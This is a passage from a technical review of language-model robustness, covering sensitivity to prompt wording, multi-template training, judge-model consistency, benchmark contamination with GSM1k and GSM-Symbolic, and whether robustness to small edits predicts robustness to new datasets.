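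They also replaced one prompt's hidden state with the other's and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the correct answer differed between the two wordings by an average of 2.49 without this change, so one wording made the correct answer about 12 times as probable as the other. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the model lowered the difference to 1.66. Replacing it halfway through lowered the difference to 1.06, and replacing it three-quarters of the way through lowered it to 0.73, or a factor of about two. This confirms that the effect of wording passes through the hidden states, but it almost has to, because making two internal states the same will make the outputs more alike whatever made the states differ.

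Liu and Chu found that typos moved the hidden state further than paraphrases in most cases. They also report that the template explains more of the variation in the next token's score than the question does. But some of their templates end in "Answer:" and others don't, so a letter is a natural next token in only some of them. Hua and colleagues identified the same difficulty in the usual scoring.

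### Training on many wordings

Training might teach models not to disperse equivalent prompts. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared several ways of doing this on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 48 datasets, most with several templates, and tested them on 11 datasets from tasks absent from training. Sadrieh's master's thesis adds two new methods to the comparison. Scores are Rouge-L, from 0 to 1.

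| Strategy | How it works | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| One template per batch | Each batch of examples uses a single wording | With Llama3.2-1B, the worst template scored 0.363, up from 0.210 after training on one template per dataset; with Qwen3-0.6B it scored 0.449, up from 0.308 |
| Full shuffling | Each batch mixes wordings and examples at random | Best average of the three batch orders on three of four models in the thesis |
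| All wordings in one batch | Each batch has every wording of the same examples | Smaller gap between templates than with one template per batch, mainly because the best template did worse |
| PPCL | Penalises different output probabilities for different wordings | Rarely better than the simpler strategies |
| CoIN | Pulls the hidden states of reworded examples together | Rarely better than the simpler strategies |
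| Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE | Resolve conflicts between the updates from different wordings | Roughly halved the variation within questions on the two small models |

Using several templates generally worked better than using one per dataset, but the gap between the best and worst template was still 40% to 57% of performance. On batch order, the paper found that one template per batch gave the most reliable gains for the worst template, while the thesis recommends full shuffling. The differences between batch orders are small and depend on the model, so using several templates seems to matter more than their order.

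On the Llama models, PPCL made the output probabilities agree on familiar tasks, but the advantage disappeared on new ones, so a method meant to make models robust to rewording failed under a distribution shift. CoIN brought hidden states together when the correct answer followed the prompt, as it does in training, but hardly at all for the prompt alone. CoIN also failed, but this doesn't refute Liu and Chu's explanation, because CoIN never produced the clustering that they consider missing.

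The new methods in the thesis address conflicts between the training updates that different wordings produce. Sadrieh computed a separate update to Llama3.2-1B for each wording of the same examples, and at least two wordings gave updates in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters. Suppose three wordings would change a parameter by +3, +2 and −4. Ordinary training averages these to +0.33. Prompt-TIES first discards the smallest updates, then chooses the sign with the larger total, which is plus here, and averages only the updates with that sign to get +2.5. Prompt-DARE discards updates at random instead.

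These methods made answers to individual questions more consistent on the two small models, but somewhat reduced accuracy on Llama3.2-1B. They did little to improve results on the worst template overall. On the 8-billion-parameter models, where training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, they had no advantage. More consistent answers are not always more correct. In one of six examples that Sadrieh inspected, the model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same wrong answer for every template.

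Another option is to rewrite the prompt instead of changing the model. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected responses to 12,000 instructions, each in 11 versions, and had a judge model score them from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores showed less variation in their scores. They call this a scaling law, but some of the effect comes from the scale's upper limit, since an instruction that averages close to 100 has little room to vary. Some of the versions also added ambiguity or unrelated text, so the responses to those may have deserved lower scores.

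The researchers noticed that the more stable instructions used technical terms and explicit directions, and built a program that adds both. It reduced variation on coding tasks by 40.7% without lowering the average score. In one example, "Check the inputs" becomes "Validate function parameters". The new wording is more stable partly because it is more specific, which helps only if the user meant function parameters.

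### Reworded medical questions

Such results can easily sound worse than they are, as a medical study shows. Alkaeed tested general and medical models on MedMCQA, a large set of medical multiple-choice questions. Some edits to the questions replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "fever" with "pyrexia", and others changed the sentence structure. The table shows what the paper calls the response rate, based on 100 trials.

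| Model | Original | Synonyms | Changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.2% | 96.1% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| BioLlama3 (medical) | 99.1% | 96.1% | 93.3% |
| BioBERT (medical) | 98.1% | 95.7% | 93.4% |

The summary says models "often break down" when the structure changes, but response rates fell by only about five points. The paper's conclusion calls nearly identical figures accuracy, while its methods section defines the response rate as the share of valid responses. The second description is more plausible, because GPT-3.5 is very unlikely to have answered 99% of medical exam questions correctly. BioBERT is even less likely to have done so, since Alkaeed used it without fine-tuning.

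One example does show a serious error. A 72-year-old smoker has a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, and the model correctly diagnoses chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. After a synonym edit, it keeps the diagnosis but ignores the required output format. After a change in sentence structure, it diagnoses fluid in the lungs. But some edits change the meaning. For example, the paper gives "stethoscope", an instrument, as a replacement for "auscultation", the act of listening to the body. The patient-message experiment by Gourabathina and colleagues, described earlier, is better evidence of a risk to patients because it subtracted the variation between repeated answers to the same message.

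### Do judge models depend on wording too?

Scoring answers with a judge model helps only if the judge is stable. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judge models on 880 items by changing the judge's instructions. One version was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Another was "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

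They also repeated each prompt unchanged, because a model may disagree with itself even on the same words. The cost of rewording is

$$\Delta = \text{agreement between wordings} - \text{agreement between repeats}$$

Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same verdict on factual statements 100% of the time when the prompt was repeated and 95.6% when it was reworded, a loss of 4.4 points. The table gives the average loss for each task. It leaves out results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time, because low agreement leaves little room for a further drop and can make the judge look less sensitive to wording than it is.

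| Judge's task | Judges included | Agreement lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 24 | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 20 | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 24 | 3.4 points |

Most of the extra loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high or low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. The loss also varied widely between judges, with Gemini 3.7 Flash losing 6.2 points on the full scale and Llama-3-8B losing 33.2. After the researchers allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only the losses on coherence and truth were clearly above two points, the smallest loss they consider important. They tested no OpenAI models.

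These results don't overturn the findings of Hua and colleagues, whose judge had the easier task of comparing a reply with a known correct answer. Its verdicts closely matched those of human markers, and replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini barely changed the scores on ARC-Challenge. Ratings without a reference answer need more caution. For instance, the scores from 1 to 100 that Xie and colleagues collected could depend considerably on how they worded the judge's instructions.

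## What counts as a new dataset for a model trained on much of the web?

Researchers who fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD had the full list of labelled questions used to train the model, so they knew that the questions in NewsQA or TriviaQA were new to it. Users of a large language model seldom have such a list. Much of the model's training text comes from the public web, where SQuAD, MNLI and GSM8K have been available for years, so even a dataset from another source may not be new to the model.

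Contamination is the presence of test questions, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. The survey *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a wider definition that includes information about a test, such as how often each label occurs. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) predicts that most public test sets with answers will end up in the collections of web text that developers commonly use.

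Suppose a model can solve a share a of some kind of question, and has also memorised the answers to a random share m of the test. Its score will be

$$\text{score} = m + (1-m)\,a$$

If a model has memorised 20% of a dataset and answers 70% of the remaining items correctly, it scores 76%. On an equally hard dataset that it has never seen, it scores 70%, which looks like a failure to generalise. If it has also memorised 20% of the second dataset, the drop disappears, although its ability is the same in both cases. Both a drop and a steady score are therefore hard to interpret without some idea of how much of each dataset the model has memorised.

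### Looking for leaked questions

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for the test questions. Developers often delete documents that share long runs of words with a benchmark (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). Matching words can miss paraphrased questions, so some developers also look for documents whose embeddings are close to those of the test questions.

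Outsiders have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. They can check whether it gives the test questions unusually high probability, or does better on the original wording than on a paraphrase. *PaCoST* (2024) compares a model's confidence on original and reworded questions, and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. It tested ten unnamed models on six benchmarks. Every benchmark looked contaminated for at least one model, and only one model looked clean on all six. But a model might also be more confident on the originals because the rewording made the questions less clear.

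Researchers can write new questions or rework old ones instead of looking for leaks. They have done both with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

### GSM1k: new questions in the old style

Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built GSM1k by having people write new problems without help from language models. Each writer received three GSM8K problems as examples and a target number of solution steps. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 remained after a second person had solved each one and reached the same answer, and 1,375 passed a final audit. The researchers then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, leaving 1,205.

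Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the new problems were harder. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. That group is too small to reveal a slight difference in difficulty, but there is no sign that the new problems are harder.

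The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. A difference of up to about 3.6 points could be chance for a single model that scores around 70%, so the pattern across a family is better evidence than most individual drops. Even the affected models had learned more than a list of answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

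To test whether leaked questions caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the GSM8K test questions:

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the i-th token of a question, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it, and c is the number of characters, used so that models with different tokenisers can be compared. Models that gave the questions higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop, a version of Mistral-7B trained with feedback on its solution steps, gave the questions fairly low probability. The Llemma models gave them high probability and had almost no drop, although their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems.

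Leaked questions are therefore probably only part of the explanation. A developer can also fit a model to a benchmark by training it on similar problems, or by releasing whichever version scores best. Either would raise the GSM8K score even if the training data contained no test questions.

All these results are for models available by July 2024. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025. Models trained after its publication may have it in their training data too.

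### GSM-Symbolic: old questions with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, generated new problems from templates instead of having people write them. They took 100 GSM8K problems, replaced the names and numbers with variables, and set rules to keep each problem solvable, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They then generated 50 versions of each problem, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models. In another set, called NoOp, they added a remark that was meant to sound relevant without affecting the answer. The table shows results for six of the models.

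| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an added remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names in the problems left scores close to the originals, but changing the numbers lowered them. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models match problems to patterns from their training data rather than reason formally.

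The drops in the second column of scores are less certain than they look. A score of 88% on 100 problems has a margin of error of about six points either way, as large as Phi-3.5-mini's drop. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, compared each model's two scores and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Of the other four, three did worse on the new versions and one, Llama-3-8B, did better. Across sets of seven unrelated models, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

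Two of the four significant results may be clerical errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same score and standard deviation on the new versions of the problems for the base and instruction-trained Llama-3-8B models, and likewise for the two Gemma-7B models. Yet on the original problems, the two Llama models differ by 13 points and the two Gemma models by 17. Copied figures could explain both Gemma-7B's apparent drop from 50% to 25.6% and Llama-3-8B's apparent rise from 61% to 74.6%.

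Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that someone who understands a problem should solve every version of it, so they allowed for no random variation and treated the score on the original problems as exact. They accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions. But in their own results, models' answers vary between versions. Since the original is just one version of each problem, the score on the originals is partly luck.

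### Larger numbers

The new problems also have larger numbers. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys: 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls. The task is to find the number of balls. The template picks a total between 100 and 500, so it can't produce the original. Ivanova and colleagues used Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on plain sums to estimate that it would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference was less than one percentage point.

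Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models and fitted this equation to each model's answers:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = u_t + \beta\,v + \gamma\,s$$

The term $u_t$ is the baseline for template t, so the equation compares each new problem with its original. The variable v is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and s measures the size of the numbers in the problem. If β is clearly negative, the new versions are harder for the model even after allowing for larger numbers.

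When the analysis did not account for number size, 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change, while chance alone would produce about one. Accounting for number size made the change no longer significant for four of the eight. The change also disappeared for five of the eight under all four other prompt formats tested, so it depended on the prompt as well as the problem. Phi-2's drop went away when the model wrote a short program for a computer to run, which suggests that the cause was poor arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except memorised patterns for two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B. All 20 models are small and now old.

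GSM-Symbolic is hard to interpret partly because it is both a perturbation and a new dataset. Each problem is an edited version of a known original, but the model has probably never seen the edited version. Changing the names leaves the correct answer the same, while changing the numbers usually alters it, as in a contrast set. A lower score could mean that the model had memorised the original, that it is sensitive to small edits, or that it is bad at arithmetic with larger numbers. GSM1k is a new dataset but not a perturbation, and its answers match GSM8K's in magnitude. Phi-2 lost 6 points on GSM1k and 12 on GSM-Symbolic, which is consistent with larger numbers causing some of the second drop.

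### The extra remarks

Ivanova and colleagues found that the losses on NoOp were statistically significant for every model. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and "five of them were a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. In another, Liam buys school supplies, and prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview wrongly calculated his bill using last year's prices.

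Other remarks may be ambiguous, like the advice about saving in the earlier section on added sentences. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reran the NoOp test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their NoOp problems, so the rerun used 945 new remarks written by Claude Opus 4.6, and scores again dropped sharply. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the remarks to be truly irrelevant. On the problems with those remarks, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be due to chance.

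The post concludes that the original findings no longer describe the best models. But the original study also tested GPT-4o, in what the post describes as the version current at the time, so the choice of remarks, not a better model, must explain why its drop disappeared. That choice is debatable, because a second model used as a judge approved 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, although the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Whatever makes a remark mislead language models may also make the judge call it ambiguous, in which case the filter removed the hardest problems along with the unfair ones.

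### Humanity's First Exam

GSM8K and its offshoots are now so easy that they no longer separate the best models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark from Google that combines unpublished questions with small variations. Its 544 prompts come in 136 families of four similar prompts, on tasks such as sorting a list, following an odd formatting rule or counting objects in a picture. In one family, one prompt asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign, and another asks for the colours of all the vowels in a phrase. Kelly and colleagues published 28 families and keep the rest private to limit contamination.

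They gave each prompt to 18 models six times. If c of n attempts are correct, two measures describe what would happen in k attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts, picked at random from n attempts, is correct. Pass^k is the chance that all k are correct. Suppose a model gets a prompt right in five of six attempts. Any four attempts include a correct one, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 ways to pick four attempts leave out the wrong one, so pass^4 is 33%.

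Kelly and colleagues score a family by multiplying the pass^4 values of its four prompts. The product is the chance that 16 attempts, four per prompt, are all correct. If the model answers the other three prompts in this family correctly every time, the family also scores 33%, although 96% of the individual attempts were correct.

The table shows the top five models and two others. The last three columns split the all-16 score by type of task.

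| Model | Single attempts | All 16 correct | Maths and symbols | Reasoning and language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 83.7% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 83.7% | 69.9% |
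| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 17.2% | 4.1% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% when all 16 attempts had to be right, compared with 96% to 98% on single attempts. Much of that gap arises because requiring 16 correct attempts in a row lowers a score. If every attempt had failed independently at the top five's average rate, the all-16 score would have been only about 60%. The actual score was much higher because the failures were concentrated on a few prompts.

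People might not do well by this standard either. Four people each answered one prompt from every family, and 90.8% of their answers were right. Someone with that accuracy and independent errors would get 16 in a row right 21% of the time. People's errors are unlikely to be independent, and Kelly and colleagues did not test anyone on a whole family.

### Prompts that always fail and prompts that sometimes fail

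A model can miss a perfect family score by failing a particular prompt every time or by getting the same prompt right on some attempts and wrong on others. Averaged over the 18 models, each kind of failure accounted for about half of the shortfall. The second kind is unrelated to robustness to a changed input, because the input is the same on every attempt.

Models differ in how consistently they fail. GPT-6.2 Astra got at least one of four attempts right on 97.9% of prompts and all four right on 97.5%, so nearly all its failures were on prompts it got wrong every time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 83.6% and 52.6%, so most of its failures were on prompts it sometimes got right.

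If a model fails a prompt because it lacks the skill, it should fail the similar prompts too. Gemini 4 Carbon's average pass^4 on single prompts was 93.8%. If failures on the four prompts were unrelated, its family score would be

$$0.938^4 = 77.4\%$$

If failures always occurred together, the figure would be close to 93.8%. It was 80.5%, so failure on one prompt did little to predict failure on the others. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had just one failed prompt.

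However, different models often failed the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that variant, compared with 11 wrong answers on the other three prompts combined. This suggests that some variants are harder than others in the same family, perhaps because an object in the picture is partly hidden. The prompts in a family can differ a good deal, as the coloured letters show, so a model that fails one of the four has not necessarily failed because of a trivial change.

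### Results without pictures

A language model classified about 73% of the wrong answers as errors in reading a picture. These errors are little evidence about robustness to changes in text. The top nine models got all 16 attempts right 83% to 97% of the time on the 57 text-only families, and 64% to 89% of the time on the 79 families with pictures.

The text results also depend on how much reasoning the user allows. With reasoning set to low, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on maths and symbols fell from 98.3% to 57.2%, while its vision score fell only from 90.2% to 83.7%. Gemini 4 Neon's overall score hardly changed.

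In 8% of wrong answers, the models answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise. Researchers found the first of these errors with altered riddles and puzzles. The low share does not mean that error has become rare, because few of the 544 prompts alter something famous.

These rates don't describe everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it in four attempts, and kept a variant only if at least one of seven did. Most of the 18 models came out after that selection, so their failures did not determine which prompts were kept. The older models used in the selection are at a disadvantage. GPT-5.5, for example, got all 16 attempts right in only 51.7% of families, and comparing that figure with GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% probably overstates how much reliability has improved.

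## Are the two failures one problem?

There are two reasons to treat failures on typos and on unfamiliar datasets as one problem. Both fit the definition in which a model trains on one distribution, D, and is applied to another, D′. A single spurious cue can also cause both, as the film studio's name did in the earlier example with two cues.

A shared definition is weak evidence that the two failures are one problem. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) looks inside the model for signs that text with typos is out-of-distribution. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into separate features, to compare the features of training text with those of text with typos. Fine-tuning guided by the difference made GPT-2, a small, old model, more robust. This supports calling typos a distribution shift, but it doesn't show that a new dataset shifts the features in the same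 way.

The shared cause is more useful because it leads to a prediction. If the same cues usually cause both failures, a remedy for one should help with the other. *Kill two birds with one stone* (2025) presents a single remedy for both in detectors of AI-written text, which is to add random noise during training. The paper tests the detector on text from unfamiliar domains after replacing a fifth of the words with synonyms or paraphrasing the text. Average accuracy was 91% with synonyms and 69% with paraphrases, higher than any competing method's. But the remedy was designed for both problems, so its success doesn't show that fixing one fixes the other.

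### Four remedies and two kinds of test

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, ran a more direct test. They measured how remedies meant to help on new datasets affected performance on edited inputs. One remedy added training datasets, another added copies of the training examples with random word edits, and a third discounted known cues. A fourth, AFLite, removed examples that were easy for a simple classifier, and they set it to remove 90% of the data.

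The question-answering model is BERT trained on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers. "Edited" is the average over six kinds of edit, including letter swaps and synonyms.

| Training | Unedited | Six other datasets | Edited | Lost to edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8 | 32.9 | 59.5 | 4.2 |
| More datasets | 65.1 | 42.7 | 61.0 | 4.1 |
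| Random word edits | 63.8 | 32.4 | 60.5 | 3.3 |
| Cues discounted | 64.6 | 34.3 | 60.6 | 4.0 |
| Filtered | 49.6 | 21.4 | 47.4 | 2.2 |

Gokhale and colleagues point out that training on more datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by about ten points but accuracy on edited questions by only 1.4. The comparison is a little unfair because the edits had lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by only 4.2 points to begin with. Still, the extra datasets barely narrowed that gap, because accuracy on unedited questions also rose by 1.3 points.

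Training on random word edits did the reverse, reducing the loss from edits by 0.9 points and slightly lowering accuracy on the other datasets. The effect is small, but the two results together suggest that the failures respond to different remedies.

### The filtered model

The results for natural language inference look like even stronger evidence against a single problem. Here Gokhale and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI.

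| Training | Unedited SNLI | Ten other test sets | Edited SNLI | Lost to edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6% | 61.7% | 79.7% | 9.9 |
| More datasets | 87.8% | 63.3% | 80.0% | 7.8 |
| Random word edits | 87.2% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 7.2 |
| Cues discounted | 81.8% | 63.4% | 80.1% | 1.7 |
| Filtered | 62.6% | 65.8% | 64.3% | −1.7 |

The filtered model did best on the other test sets and worst on edited text. But its accuracy on unedited text had also fallen, from 89.6% to 62.6%. Judged by how much accuracy dropped from unedited to edited text, it was the most robust of the five, and edits even seemed to improve its accuracy.

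That improvement is hard to believe. The mildest edits lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 0.2 points, to 89.4%. With the same edits, the filtered model scored 72.3%, almost ten points above the 62.6% given as its clean accuracy. The 62.6% probably comes from a different, harder set of examples. In the original work on AFLite, Le Bras and colleagues measured nearly the same accuracy on the examples left after filtering. If the filtered model's true clean accuracy was about 72%, edits lowered it by roughly 8 points, or 11%, the same proportion as for the ordinary model. Filtering would then have made the model worse at SNLI in general without changing its sensitivity to edits.

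Another problem with the comparison is that the gain on other test sets and the loss on edited text may come from two different filtered models. The HANS scores of the ordinary and filtered models match those of Le Bras and colleagues to the decimal, but their filter kept a third of SNLI, not a tenth.

The gain is also weak evidence about new datasets, because all of it comes from HANS, the template sentences on which the word-overlap shortcut fails. The average change on the other seven test sets was close to zero. One of those seven, "noise", consists of MNLI examples with spelling errors, so this experiment treats some typos as an unfamiliar distribution and others as edits.

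Gokhale and colleagues conclude that robustness to attacks and accuracy on new data are positively correlated. They measured this only on images of digits, by varying the amount of training data. More data improved both scores, which would produce a correlation even if the two failures had nothing else in common.

### If small edits don't matter, do new datasets?

The opposite experiment trains a model against small input changes and tests it on new datasets. In *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) report such an experiment and prove a theorem that is the best theoretical argument that the two failures are one problem.

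Let ℓ(x) be a model's loss on input x. Suppose that, averaged over the training inputs, the worst change of size 2r or less alters the loss by at most ε:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le 2r} |\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\Big] \le \epsilon$$

Now take a new distribution Q that lies within distance r of the old one. This means that each new input can be paired with an old input no more than r away, in such a way that the pairing accounts for all of both distributions. Then, with probability at least 1 − θ,

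$$\text{loss on } Q \;\le\; \text{training loss} + \epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\theta)}{n}}$$

where M is the largest possible loss, d is the number of coordinates in an input, D measures how spread out the inputs are and n is the number of training examples. The idea is simple. If every new text is a slightly altered old text, and slight alterations barely affect the loss, then the new dataset can't do much harm.

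Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes useless for distributions far from the original. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that this separates the two failures, because an adversarial example stays close to the original by design, while a change in a spurious cue can move the data arbitrarily far. An IMDb review may be hundreds of words longer than anything in SST-2, so it isn't a slightly altered version of an SST-2 review. The theorem also assumes that the same text would get the same label in both datasets, which fails when labelling rules differ.

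Even for nearby distributions, the bound is too loose to be informative about a model like BERT. A text of 128 tokens becomes a list of about 98,000 numbers, and SST-2 has about 67,000 training examples. With these sizes and an exponent that is always greater than 1, the last term alone is more than 1.4 times M, so the bound is higher than the loss can ever be.

Yi and colleagues trained BERT with worst-case perturbations of its embeddings. This raised accuracy on IMDb after training on SST-2 from 90.1% to 91.5%, and accuracy on SST-2 after training on IMDb from 87.0% to 88.5%. Performance on the original datasets changed much less, so the gains weren't simply due to a model that was better overall. Accuracy between genres of MNLI rose by one to two points. On a task of rating how similar two sentences are, scores rose for two changes of dataset and fell for two others.

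These gains are small but seem real, though they may not come from robustness to edits. Altinisik and colleagues found that this kind of training hardly protected BERT from actual word substitutions. If so, the method helped with new datasets without fixing the failure on small input changes, perhaps because the perturbations kept BERT from fitting the training data too closely.

### Two hundred image classifiers

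The largest test of whether one kind of robustness predicts the other used pictures. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 models in 213 conditions. Some conditions used pictures altered with noise, blur, simulated fog or adversarial changes. Others used unaltered pictures from new sources, such as ImageNetV2, which was collected by repeating the procedure that created the standard ImageNet test set.

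Taori and colleagues compared models by effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what the ordinary score predicts, to allow for differences in general accuracy. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corrupted pictures correlated at 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05. Awadalla and colleagues later used effective robustness to compare question-answering models.

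One exception was a test in which the new pictures were neighbouring frames of a video, and a model had to classify the worst frame correctly. Adversarially trained models scored an average of 6.7 points above expectation on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. Neighbouring frames differ only slightly, so this fits the condition in the theorem. But the training that made these models more stable also made them less accurate overall. On the first dataset, an ordinary model of the same design was still about 8.5 points more accurate on the worst frames.

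The other exception doesn't fit the theorem. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, one adversarially trained model scored 22.7 points above expectation and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinarily trained counterpart. Yi and colleagues had named this dataset as an example of data too far from the original for their bound to apply. So something besides distance must also affect whether robustness carries over.

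Training on much larger and more varied data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts. It helped little on ImageNetV2, where the best such model reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

This is strong evidence that a model can have one kind of robustness without the other, because it covers so many models and controls for their general accuracy. How far it applies to language is uncertain, since attackers can't change text gradually as they can pixels. Taori and colleagues cite Belinkov and Bisk's translation experiments as a similar result for text, but those experiments compared two kinds of small edits, artificial misspellings and human ones.

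### Three language models, three answers

Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, asked the same question about Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B. They used two benchmarks of adversarial edits and two datasets they assumed were new to the models, product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart and medical cases from DDXPlus. Each model answered the questions unchanged, with suspected noise removed, and rewritten to resemble familiar examples. Yang and colleagues then rescaled the accuracies and fitted a line relating the scores on the two kinds of benchmark.

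The line was roughly flat for the smaller Llama, sloped down for the larger one and sloped up for Mixtral. Yang and colleagues suggest that size and design might explain the difference. But each benchmark contributed only three or four scores per model, and they say that one poor result strongly influenced the negative slope. At least one score also looks like a misprint. After rewriting, the smaller Llama has an accuracy of 60.0% on the medical cases but a recall of 16.0%, while the two figures are identical for every other entry in that table. With so few points, an error of that size could change the direction of a line, and the three different slopes are what one might expect from chance.

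Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, tested ten models on the same two datasets and on six adversarial tests. Models that made fewer errors on the adversarial tests tended to score higher on the new datasets. The correlation works out at about 0.83 for the medical cases and 0.55 for the product reviews.

This may look like support for a single problem, but the comparison has no scores on ordinary text, so it can't separate robustness from general ability. Some pairs of models also break the pattern. DeBERTa and ChatGPT both had an F1 score of 60.6 on the product reviews, while their average error on the adversarial tests was 58% and 34%. (Some of those tests selected examples that had fooled models similar to DeBERTa, which puts it at a disadvantage.)

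### Passing one test and failing another

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) compared several kinds of test on partly overlapping groups of models. They fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters, using pairs of training and test data from recent papers. For 14 pairs, at least one model scored above 90% on familiar data and lost no more than three points on the new dataset. They consider the shifts in these pairs largely solved.

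Results on other tests were worse. Models that identified duplicate Quora questions with at least 89% accuracy scored as low as 51% on CheckList, a collection of simple tests of skills such as handling negation and typos. For contrast sets, Gupta and colleagues mainly tested a different model, Flan-T5-11B. The share of sets answered entirely correctly was usually far below ordinary accuracy.

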